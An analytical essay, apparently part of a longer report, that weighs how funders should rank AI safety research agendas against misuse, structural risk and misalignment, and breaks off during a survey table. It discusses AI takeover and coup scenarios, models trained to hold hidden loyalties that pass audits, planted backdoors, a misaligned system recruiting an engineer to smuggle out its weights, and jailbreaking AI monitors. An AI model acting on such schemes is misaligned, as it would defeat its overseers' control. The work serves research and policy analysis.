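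DNA screening shows why this objection is serious. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. An effective check could stop a terrorist who got advice from a closed model, an open-weight model, a stolen model or no AI at all. Jailbreak robustness would help only against a terrorist who used a closed model.

Casper and Mindermann think that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that AI developers need stronger incentives to use them. They describe the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature, and say the main difficulties are adoption and common standards. Where safeguards exist but developers don't use them, a legal duty to use them might prevent more harm than a better safeguard would.

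One commenter on O'Gara's post suggested that policy might be the best reason to care about misuse, because governments will restrict dangerous models only if someone shows that they are dangerous. Another replied that this was a reason to test what models can do, and that countermeasures would not help much. Counting the political benefits of misuse work would therefore favour evaluations over unlearning and jailbreak robustness.

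O'Gara would accept much of this, since he recommended legal liability, biosecurity and cybersecurity alongside robustness. The objection is strong for a funder who can pay for anything and should compare a grant for jailbreak research with one for DNA screening. It is weaker for a funder who supports only alignment research, or for a machine-learning researcher with no training in biology, because they still have to choose among the five agendas, which differ in how much they do about misuse. Some security measures also need alignment research to work. For example, the monitors in Greenblatt's plan are AI models, and an attacker will try to jailbreak them too.

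## The case for counting structural risk

In 2019, most discussions of AI policy divided the dangers into misuse by people and accidental failures of AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division hides many causes of harm. It draws attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system fails. Policymakers then concentrate on that step, for example by writing ethical guidelines for engineers or punishing offenders.

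Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal crash in early 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. A better vision system would not have helped. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that more and better engineers might have helped, but that the pressures on engineers also had to change, which usually takes regulation and legal liability.

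Technology can also cause harm when it works perfectly and nobody abuses it. On one prominent account of the First World War, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. AI might create similar pressure in a nuclear crisis. If it helped one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state might fear losing them in a surprise attack and escalate first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

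In their article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing one person's behaviour would have made much difference to the risk. If not, they look for causes in the situation that person faced. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, cite the article and use much the same test to define structural risk.

The test leaves some overlap. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks where such causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. This matters for a ranking because a funder who enters the same harm under two headings will count it twice. The funder can avoid this by counting as structural only the harm that would remain if nobody misused AI and every system did what its developer intended. The post *What we're missing* argues that this harm could still be catastrophic, because advanced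 AI would bring great upheaval no matter how safely people designed and used it.

### How people could lose influence over systems that obey them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a detailed account of how this might happen. It starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control, but employers also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The United States economy relies on people as both buyers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

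Suppose AI systems become cheaper and better than people at more and more jobs. Firms that insist on human approval for every decision will lose business to faster rivals. Training a human expert takes years, but a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power and pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for the copy. As more people expect machines to take over their work, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

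Wages would eventually fall, so households would have less to spend and firms would have less reason to make what households want. People might still live well for some time on investments or government payments. But a growing share of the economy would serve other purposes, such as building computing infrastructure for AI systems, and people would have less and less say over what the economy produced.

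A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. If AI systems also staffed the police and the army, fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders, and the government could predict protests and shut them down before they grew.

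People might not be able to use their remaining influence to stop this. If they voted for the state to share out the wealth from AI, they would depend for their income on a state that needed little from them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against limits on AI. Culture might not help either. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, which limited how destructive they could become, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even if it ruined its human followers. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford to live.

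The outcome does not require any AI system to disobey anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes how one part of this handover could reinforce itself. Governments and companies turn to language models for help with hard strategic decisions. Good advice on such questions is hard to tell from bad, so mistakes go unnoticed and trust grows. Managers then check the advice less carefully, and other organisations take its wide use as a sign that it works. The damage from bad advice therefore grows faster than the number of people who ask the models for help. Pilditch calls this misuse, by which he means relying on a tool for work it may do badly, not using it to hurt anyone.

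The early steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument are the most convincing, because firms already have strong reasons to replace expensive labour. The claim about governments relies more on analogy, and the analogy has exceptions, such as Norway. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive the change if they are in place early enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while firms still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

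There is no good measure of how likely the worst outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. That is one person's judgement, but a funder who put the chance at only 5 per cent would still have to treat structural risk as large.

### Why developers cut safety when their rivals do

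Competition also affects how carefully companies build AI. Suppose two companies are racing to build a system worth 100 to whichever finishes first and nothing to the other. Each can be careful or hasty. If a careful company wins, its system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would leave both companies with nothing. If a hasty company wins, the chance is 22 per cent. Two companies that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a hasty company beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time.

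A company's expected gain is its chance of winning, times the chance that its system is safe, times 100. A hasty company with a careful rival can therefore expect 0.8 × 0.78 × 100 = 62.4. These are the expected gains for each choice, using the invented figures above:

| Company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful | 49 | 19.6 |
| Hasty | 62.4 | 39 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and expect a payoff of 39 each, although they could have expected 49 each if both had been careful. Their haste raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 22 per cent. The danger counts as structural because if one company became careful, the chance would fall only to 18 per cent, since its hasty rival would probably win.

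A government can change these incentives by punishing haste, but no authority can do the same to rival states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, an American defence policymaker, who thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. If both sides reason like this, one side's suspicion that the other has started is enough to lead both to build the weapons, even if neither wants them.

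Real companies also have reasons to be careful, such as fear of lawsuits. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview broadly suggests that a leading developer can hold back. But the model would predict the apparently abandoned commitments that the Midas Project describes.

Technical research can change the outcome of a race by reducing how much safety slows a company down. Suppose better tools let careful companies work almost as fast as hasty ones, so that a hasty company beats a careful one only 58 per cent of the time. A company then has a higher payoff if it is careful, whatever its rival does: 49 rather than 45.2 if the rival is careful, and 41.2 rather than 39 if the rival is hasty. Both companies can be careful without an agreement, and the chance of a catastrophe returns to 2 per cent.

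But research that only makes haste less dangerous can backfire. Suppose the hasty company's advantage is still 58 per cent, and a new safeguard cuts the danger from a hasty system from 22 per cent to 12 per cent. A company now scores higher by hurrying than by taking care, whether its rival is careful (51 versus 49) or hasty (44 versus 41.2). Both companies therefore hurry, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 2 per cent to 12 per cent.

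This result holds only if the race is already close to the tipping point. If haste still gave the original 80 per cent advantage, both companies would hurry with or without the new safeguard, so adding it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 22 to 12 per cent. AI control could have either effect, since it is meant to make it safer to use a system that nobody has shown to be trustworthy. Its value depends partly on whether companies would have waited without it.

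### Power concentration and the choice of label

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses a danger that is harder to classify. It argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a state, including an established democracy, because AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose help a coup would otherwise require.

Forethought identifies three ways in which AI would make a coup easier. A head of state could deploy AI soldiers and officials that obey no one else. The chief executive of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that pass every test and show their loyalty only when they can act on it. A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan political strategy. These methods need AI that surpasses top human experts in such fields. In 2025,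 Forethought thought such AI could plausibly exist within five or ten years.

Secret loyalties are especially worrying because AI systems could pass them on. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's engineers with obedient AI systems. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to its successor. Eventually the army buys robots that the company's systems helped design, and no human except the executive needs to have known about the plan.

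Forethought proposes four technical measures to prevent this:

| Measure | What the developer would do | Closest agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Robust guardrails | Train models to refuse to help with coups, have several independent groups try to break the refusals, and review logs for patterns that no single conversation reveals | Jailbreak robustness |
| Alignment audits | Give auditors access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the training code, so that they can look for hidden loyalties | Interpretability audits |
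| Information security | Require several people's permission to use a model without guardrails, divide development between teams, and keep digital fingerprints that reveal tampering with the finished model | None of the five |
| Stress tests of the whole system | Have a team try to obtain a model without guardrails and to plant a secret loyalty | AI control, which uses similar exercises |

These measures have to stop even senior executives, who are harder to stop than ordinary customers. Guardrails also have to handle requests that look innocent. Planning a coup can involve legal activities such as lobbying, and someone searching for weaknesses in military software may be trying to repair them. Audits may miss a well-hidden loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports low detection rates for auditors who could not examine the models' internals.

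Google DeepMind's definitions put an AI-assisted coup and the regime it creates in different risk categories. A general who breaks a company's rules by using its model to plan a coup is committing misuse, and Shah and colleagues include the concentration of power among the reasons to expect worse misuse. But they list AI's ability to make dictatorships more stable as a structural risk.

The chief executive with the secretly loyal systems is harder to classify. The plot is misuse if "the developer's intent" means the company's official policy, but not if it means the executive's own wishes. It does not seem structural either, since changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's paper, said in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that to him "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation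 was in the wrong, but the executive clearly was.

Other classifications put power concentration among harms to society as a whole. This also makes sense, because if a company's best systems answer to one person, stopping that person leaves the same opportunity for a successor. Forethought suspects that many potential coup leaders would act only if they had an easy chance to seize power, so removing that chance could prevent more coups than catching individual plotters.

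The choice matters because funders tend to estimate an agenda's effect for a whole category at a time. Suppose that misuse by outsiders has a size of 30 and coups by insiders a size of 20. A given grant for jailbreak robustness would remove 2 per cent of the outsider risk but only 0.2 per cent of the insider risk, because insiders can often get hold of a model without guardrails. The same grant for interpretability audits would remove 0.2 per cent of the outsider risk and 1 per cent of the insider risk. A funder could deal with coups in any of these ways:

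| Treatment of coups | Credit for robustness | Credit for audits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as misuse and assume the same effects as for outsiders | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Count them as structural and assume technical work has no effect | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Estimate the effects on coups separately | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Either label makes robustness look ten times as valuable as audits. With a separate estimate, it is only about two and a half times as valuable. If audits also led by 0.40 for their effect on misalignment, they would rank above robustness overall with the separate estimate but below it under either label. The figures are invented, but the error is easy to make. A funder can avoid it by giving coups their own line in the calculation, whichever label it uses for them.

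### Which agendas gain and which lose

Multi-agent safety research gains most clearly from counting structural risk, because gradual disempowerment and racing both arise from interactions among many people and systems. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to preserve human values and influence in a society that contains many AI systems. They also want better measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how well these systems can persuade people.

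Cooperative AI also gains. It studies how AI systems and the people they act for can reach agreements and keep them. In the race above, both companies would be better off if each could promise to be careful and check that the other kept its promise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest building tools for bargaining, and AI delegates that would represent a person's interests faithfully while keeping up with faster competitors. But delegates that bargained well for the firms that owned them might form a cartel at everyone else's expense. These are ideas for research, and their effects could be small or even negative.

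Searching for hidden loyalties ranks higher if power concentration counts as a risk, whichever category it falls under. Much of the work overlaps with scheming research and interpretability audits, since a secretly loyal system and a scheming one both hide an aim. But somebody planted the loyalty, so auditors may also find evidence of it in the training data or the code.

Work that only makes one system obey one principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for, ranks lower when structural risk is counted. People can lose influence over society even if every firm's system obeys the firm, and this work does little to stop that. It may even speed up the loss. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments may prefer AI systems to human officials because well-controlled systems would not challenge authority for reasons of conscience.

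Alignment research could also make coups more likely. Forethought notes that people are less likely to attempt one with obviously misaligned systems. Good tests for scheming might reassure a plotter that the AI soldiers would obey. But without such tests, an overconfident plotter might go ahead anyway and lose control to the AI. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, argued that a human coup attempt would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, since the plotter would have to trust them and could not easily use other people to keep them in check.

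The risk depends on whom the system learns to obey and what it learns to refuse. The same training methods could make a military robot follow the law or follow the president. But Forethought's guardrails would not work if developers could not get models to follow rules reliably. Research on reliable training should therefore keep some credit, and it deserves more if it comes with work on how a system should respond when a leader's orders conflict with the law.

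Some measures reduce one risk but increase another. A company that gives only a few employees access to its best hacking system makes the system harder for criminals to use, but also gives those employees an advantage over everyone else. Forethought recommends sharing such a system first with the people who secure critical infrastructure, with several parties monitoring. It thinks strategic planning abilities should usually be available much more widely. A ranking that counted only misuse would favour tightly restricting access to both.

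### Whether governance should get the credit

The strongest reply is that structural risks are large but should not affect the order of technical agendas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows a scenario in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream of the technology, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their plan for similar reasons.

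If all five agendas have almost no effect on a risk, counting it strengthens the case for other kinds of work but doesn't change how the agendas rank against each other, as the formula showed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the field for a similar reason, and they cited the Montreal Protocol as evidence that countries can sometimes agree to limit a technology's harmful effects.

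The reply is largely right about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' more immediate proposals include taxes on AI revenue, legal requirements for human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect measures that restrict AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries would gain by evading them, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Unlearning a model's knowledge of pathogens or finding a scheming system would not provide such a plan. Technical researchers could still help measure the problem, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that international rules need technical means of checking compliance, but neither task belongs to the five agendas.

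The reply is weaker for racing, because any agenda can make safety more or less of a burden on companies. A background monitor may barely slow a company down, while a three-month audit could make it lose its lead. These differences can be larger between two projects in the same agenda than between two agendas, so they are more useful for choosing projects than for ranking agendas.

The reply fails for coups, if they count as structural at all. Audits and guardrails could plausibly make a coup harder, and unlearning would probably do much less. But even here the technical work depends on governance. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, and it expects them to last longer if contracts, laws and independent auditors protect them. A better auditing method does little to constrain a chief executive who can cancel the audit, so a funder worried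 about coups may need to pay for lawyers as well as interpretability researchers.

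## Arguments that misuse and misalignment cannot be scored separately

A funder using the ranking formula estimates an agenda's effects on misalignment and misuse separately, then adds the two. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that work that reduces misalignment may itself increase misuse. Richard Ngo raises a more basic objection in his 2024 talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, where he doubts that the two risks are worth telling apart.

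### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as a system that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, a more demanding definition than Google DeepMind's. They assume that such a system could overpower humanity, so the danger depends on the goals of the system or whoever directs it.

A misaligned system might try to take over. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. A system whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible would not be hostile to people, but it could prove more if it had all the world's computers and nobody could switch it off.

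One objection is that vast power may help no more than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that vast power seems to help more than moderate power with many open-ended goals. (Maximising pleasure is an open-ended goal, whereas having fun tonight is not.) They also think a sufficiently superior system could take over with few of those drawbacks. This second reply depends heavily on their assumption about how capable AGI will be, and would be much weaker for a system only slightly better than its human opponents. They claim only that the argument is credible, not that it is established.

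In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that an AI system would be dangerous even if developers succeeded in aligning it. A completely aligned system tries, by definition, to do whatever its operators want, so it would help them rule the world if they wanted to. A small group that controlled the only such system could have far more power than any existing technology provides. Even if its first operators were decent people, they could change their minds or lose control of it to someone worse. On this view, the danger lasts as long as aligned systems exist, whereas the danger of misalignment would mostly end once people knew how to build aligned systems reliably.

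A dictator could not count on a misaligned AGI to carry out a long plan, so misuse on the largest scale seems to require that alignment research has largely succeeded. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the resulting problem the AGI alignment dilemma, because a misaligned system may take over, but aligning it may allow its owners to do so instead.

### Why the dilemma depends on circumstances

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that both dangers are serious, but they reject Friederich's argument from the definition of alignment because it depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system aligned with one chief executive may ignore everybody else, while one aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would leave nobody's interests out. This answers Friederich's argument but leaves open how to build such a system and what it should do when those interests conflict.

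Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable to help anyone else seize it. Partial alignment could also combine the dangers of misuse and misalignment, since a system might follow orders well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack and still turn on its operators later.

It also matters whether a system keeps up with changes in what people want. A statically aligned system shares its operators' goals as they are now, while a dynamically aligned one continues to share them as they change. A would-be dictator will probably have to revise his plans many times, so dynamic alignment would be more useful to him. Static alignment offers less scope for misuse, but it can turn into misalignment when the operators' goals change.

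Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore describe a tradeoff instead of a strict dilemma. They expect more alignment to reduce the risk of takeover and increase the risk of misuse if nothing else changes, but they can imagine research that avoids this tradeoff. For example, developers might build systems that rely on learned habits instead of long-range plans, or give them goals with clear limits. Whether alignment research makes misuse more likely is then an empirical question, and the answer may differ between techniques.

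### Which techniques could help a wrongdoer

In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these preferences, then trains the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Constitutional AI is similar, except that a language model supplies the feedback. In representation engineering, researchers identify the pattern in a model's internal activity that represents, say, honesty, and insert it to make the model more honest, or insert another pattern to make it less honest.

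These techniques do not care what they are used for. A developer can reward a model for refusing to explain nerve agents or for explaining them well. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train. How much a technique helps a wrongdoer depends largely on what access he has to the model:

| Technique | Customers | The developer's staff | Thieves of model weights |
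|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback, constitutional AI | Can exploit a more helpful model, and can retrain it if the company allows fine-tuning | Can retrain the model to serve their own goals | Can do what staff can |
| Representation engineering | Cannot use it unless the weights are public | Can change the model's behaviour from inside | Can do what staff can |
| Robustness | Find the model harder to jailbreak | Gain no obvious new power | Gain no obvious new power |

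The case against feedback training is least clear for misuse by ordinary customers. Companies use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and the harmlessness training is meant to prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that people can get round the resulting refusals with jailbreaks or remove them with a little further training, but they recognise that this alone does not show that the technique makes misuse more likely. They argue that a model without training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less useful to a criminal, even if nobody had taught it to refuse anything.

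Whether feedback training increases or reduces misuse therefore depends on the comparison. It may well increase misuse compared with leaving a model in its raw state, but adding harmlessness training to a model that has learned only to be helpful reduces misuse. The second comparison is usually closer to the choice a funder faces today, because companies already train their models to be helpful.

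The argument is stronger for developers' staff. A staff member who wants a system to serve him needs a reliable way to make it do so, and both feedback training and representation engineering are attempts to provide one. He could use them to overwrite the goals of a system that started out safe. A government could also force staff to do this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider theft of model weights an important source of misuse risk, but they do not analyse it separately because thieves would be in much the same position as staff.

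Robustness research, which tries to make a system's behaviour stable without choosing what that behaviour should be, seems to carry less misuse risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct route from it to a misuse catastrophe. They do mention an indirect risk, that people could not redirect a perfectly robust system if its original goals were bad. People would also be unable to redirect it if an insider had chosen those goals.

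They also propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to reduce the risk of takeover without giving anyone finer control over what AI systems do. They think methods from AI control are promising too. Control does not require anyone to shape a system's goals, so it would help a plotter less than a better training method would. It might still help him somewhat, since control is meant to get useful work safely out of an untrusted system, which a plotter may also want to do.

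### How far the tradeoff argument goes

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. They looked at only a few techniques in a young field, and developers may use different ones within a few years. They did not assess scheming research or unlearning. Their argument concerns AGI, and they expect any similar tradeoff in current systems to be less severe.

A very capable agent might also resist misuse by itself. If it had a stable goal of refusing to help with coups and were more capable than the people trying to misuse it, it would probably succeed. But developers might not give it that goal, since customers want assistants that do as they are told. Safety researchers also often want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or repurpose them. Corrigibility helps if the system has the wrong goals and its operators have good ones, but it also lets operators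 with bad goals replace a system's good ones.

Another problem is that the argument is mainly about alignment research as a whole. If all of this research had failed, nobody could rely on AGI to run a dictatorship, but it does not follow that one more grant would make a dictatorship much more likely. If the grant only replaced work that a company would have done anyway, it would add little to misuse risk and do little to reduce misalignment risk. Both effects would be smaller, but it would still be unclear which was larger.

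Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up on alignment either, because even if every alignment technique increased misuse risk, the reduction in misalignment risk might be worth it. They see less of a tradeoff in governance. Slowing a race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm could reduce one risk without increasing the other. Publishing model weights is an exception. It lets more people misuse a model and makes safe deployment harder to ensure, but it also helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few people to monopolise powerful AI.

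### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Ngo presented his talk as a provocation. He argued that the distinction between misuse and misalignment made more sense when AI systems were tools. A person misuses an AI agent by telling it to do something harmful, such as steal a bank password. From then on, the agent may behave much like a misaligned agent that does the same thing without being told to, so the two cases may differ only in the first step.

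Ngo argues on technical grounds that preventing misuse and preventing misalignment involve much of the same work. A company needs much the same tools to monitor its AI systems for sabotage as it does to monitor its users for criminal requests. Deceptive alignment resembles a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it receives an input that an attacker chose in advance. In both cases, researchers have to find rare inputs that would make the model behave very differently. Ngo also compares jailbreaks with secret messages between AI systems, since both are inputs that lead a system to do something bad.

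These comparisons are good evidence that researchers can share tools and skills, but weaker evidence that a defence against one danger will work against the other. As AISI warns, a safeguard built to catch human criminals may fail against an AI system that is trying to subvert it. A company can ban a customer who keeps sending jailbreaks, but it can't solve misalignment by banning its own model. Someone who plants a backdoor can also test it against known detection methods first, whereas nobody does this for a goal that arises by accident in training.

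Ngo argues that, for governance purposes, each category groups together very different actors. People who worry about terrorists making bioweapons often want to keep powerful models closed. But states may be more likely to build the worst bioweapons, and they will have powerful AI whether or not companies publish it. Open models might do more good than harm against states because defenders could use them. Misaligned systems vary just as much, since one on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that serves a million customers or runs throughout a major army.

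Ngo proposes replacing both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist group, a company that breaks the law, or something larger. He thinks defenders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge, and should pay more attention to the coalition's size. Small coalitions raise the concern that AI will spread too widely, while large ones raise the concern that too few people will control it. Ngo suspects that Democrats worry more about the first danger and Republicans more about the second, and he wants a way of thinking that would keep AI safety from splitting along party lines.

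His governance argument shows that "misuse" is often too broad a category for choosing policies. That is a reason to divide it, for example by estimating terrorism and coups separately, but not necessarily to merge it with misalignment. The category of misaligned coalitions also leaves out some harms. Someone who uses a chatbot to poison his neighbours may have no interest in power, and a loan-scoring model that discriminates against a minority is not part of any plot. The category is therefore most useful for thinking about takeovers and coups.

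### A system with a human helper

Google DeepMind's example of a misaligned system that recruits someone to smuggle out its weights is a good test of the proposal. Suppose the recruit is an engineer, who copies the weights to a server outside the company. The system could not have moved them alone, and the engineer would not have thought of doing so, so classifying the theft as only misalignment or only misuse leaves out one of the two contributors.

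Ngo's proposal works well here. If the company limits how much data can leave its network, it can stop the theft without knowing who suggested it. The distinction still matters for earlier steps. The threat of prison might deter the engineer but probably not the system, which could look for another helper. Retraining the system might remove the original motive but would not stop a different engineer from stealing the weights for money.

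The case also causes trouble for the formula, even if such thefts get their own line, as coups do, to avoid counting them twice. Suppose the expected harm from these thefts is 10. AI control would stop half of them by catching the system's messages to the engineer, and stricter limits on staff access would also stop half, so either measure alone is worth 5. If they work independently, the second measure stops only half of the thefts that get past the first, so it adds 2.5. Together they are worth 7.5, not the 10 that separate scores would give. The value of a defence against misaligned systems therefore depends partly on what the funder has already done about untrustworthy people.

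### A model loyal to one executive

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone deliberately gives a model so that it serves a particular person or organisation without disclosing this to its users or auditors. The overlap between defences against such a model and defences against scheming matters for a ranking.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secretly loyal model would have to hide its aim, as a scheming system does, and also resist retraining. If an executive planted the loyalty in the ninth month of a year's training, the last three months might remove it. He would need to teach the model to protect the loyalty, perhaps by pretending to be aligned when evaluators tried to change it. Research on detecting scheming could therefore help expose him.

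Other alignment research could help the executive. He wants the model to be loyal to him and otherwise normal, but training is not always that precise. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code also began to endorse violence and say that AI should enslave humans. An executive whose model did something similar would soon be found out. However, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites two more recent experiments in which planted loyalties worked as intended without spreading to other behaviour. Better methods for shaping a model's goals would make his plan more likely to work, which is the tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

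The same post gives reasons to keep secret loyalties separate from accidental misalignment. The culprit would probably have to tell an automated AI researcher what to do, so investigators could look for evidence in the chat logs. Auditors could also test for loyalty to particular people. The post estimates about 25 high-priority suspects, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if all technical insiders are included. No similar list exists for the goals a model might develop by accident. If the culprit is caught and loses access, the company can also retrain the model with more confidence than it could an accidentally misaligned one, which might become misaligned again.

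Another reason is that one plotter probably could not corrupt every company's models, so models from different companies could check one another, whereas all of them might be misaligned if alignment is very hard. The post also suggests that defenders could copy a plotter's method to learn what traces it leaves, though it calls this a weak claim.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* goes too far in concluding from these reasons that secret loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than misalignment. An executive can find out which tests the auditors use and train the model to pass them, and may also control the chat logs. The post itself expects one company to pull ahead, in which case there may be no equally capable model to check the leader's. The monitoring system could also be corrupted. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports an experiment in which 32 poisoned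 training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier of the kind that companies use to screen their models.

Even so, these defences differ enough to be worth separating, because searching for a plotter's instructions will not find a goal that nobody planted. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues in its abstract that a specific beneficiary gives defenders something to look for, which they lack when misalignment emerges by itself.

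Real cases can be harder to classify. In July 2025 it emerged that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, there was no plot and no misaligned coalition, and the behaviour would count as misalignment under Google DeepMind's broad definition. A test for favouritism towards Musk could still have detected it, even though there would have been no instructions from a culprit to find.

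### What this means for a ranking

Neither challenge rules out ranking agendas by adding up their effects. An agenda that reduces misalignment but increases misuse gets a negative score for misuse, which the formula allows.

A more serious difficulty is that the sizes of the risks depend on each other. If alignment research succeeds, takeover by a misaligned system becomes less likely, but AGI becomes more useful to a dictator. A funder making one small grant can reasonably treat both sizes as fixed, but that assumption fails for a government large enough to decide whether alignment succeeds. Such a government should compare the whole future in which alignment succeeds with the one in which it fails, instead of adding up the values of separate grants.

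Negative effects are most plausible for work that gives developers finer control over a model's goals, which some projects within an agenda do more than others. An interpretability tool that can only reveal a hidden loyalty helps a plotter less than one that can also insert it, although he could use either to check his work. In scheming research, a test that exposes deception is probably less useful to him than a training method that makes models reliably obey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that alignment papers include a short assessment of how people could misuse their methods, which would help funders make these distinctions.

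Some agendas also deserve credit for reducing both misuse and misalignment. An audit that can find both accidental goals and planted loyalties may prevent two different harms, so counting both is not double counting. But the funder should estimate the two effects separately, because an audit that finds an accidental goal may miss a loyalty that an executive has carefully hidden.

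## Expert estimates of misuse risk relative to misalignment risk

Public estimates of the danger from AI are often single figures. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, estimated a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both as evidence that misaligned AI is a serious threat, but neither figure, as quoted, separates misalignment from misuse.

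Early surveys also asked experts to estimate the total risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, and technical researchers at around 7 per cent.

Ranking the research agendas requires the ratio of misuse risk to misalignment risk, which cannot be calculated from the total risk alone. Suppose two people both estimate the total risk at 20 per cent, but one attributes 16 percentage points to misuse and 4 to misalignment, while the other does the reverse. If both kinds of catastrophe would be equally bad, the first person's ratio is 4 and the second's is 0.25.

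### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

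For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make reasonable and cost-effective efforts.

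These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the risks that matter most here, with the number of experts who claimed relevant expertise:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
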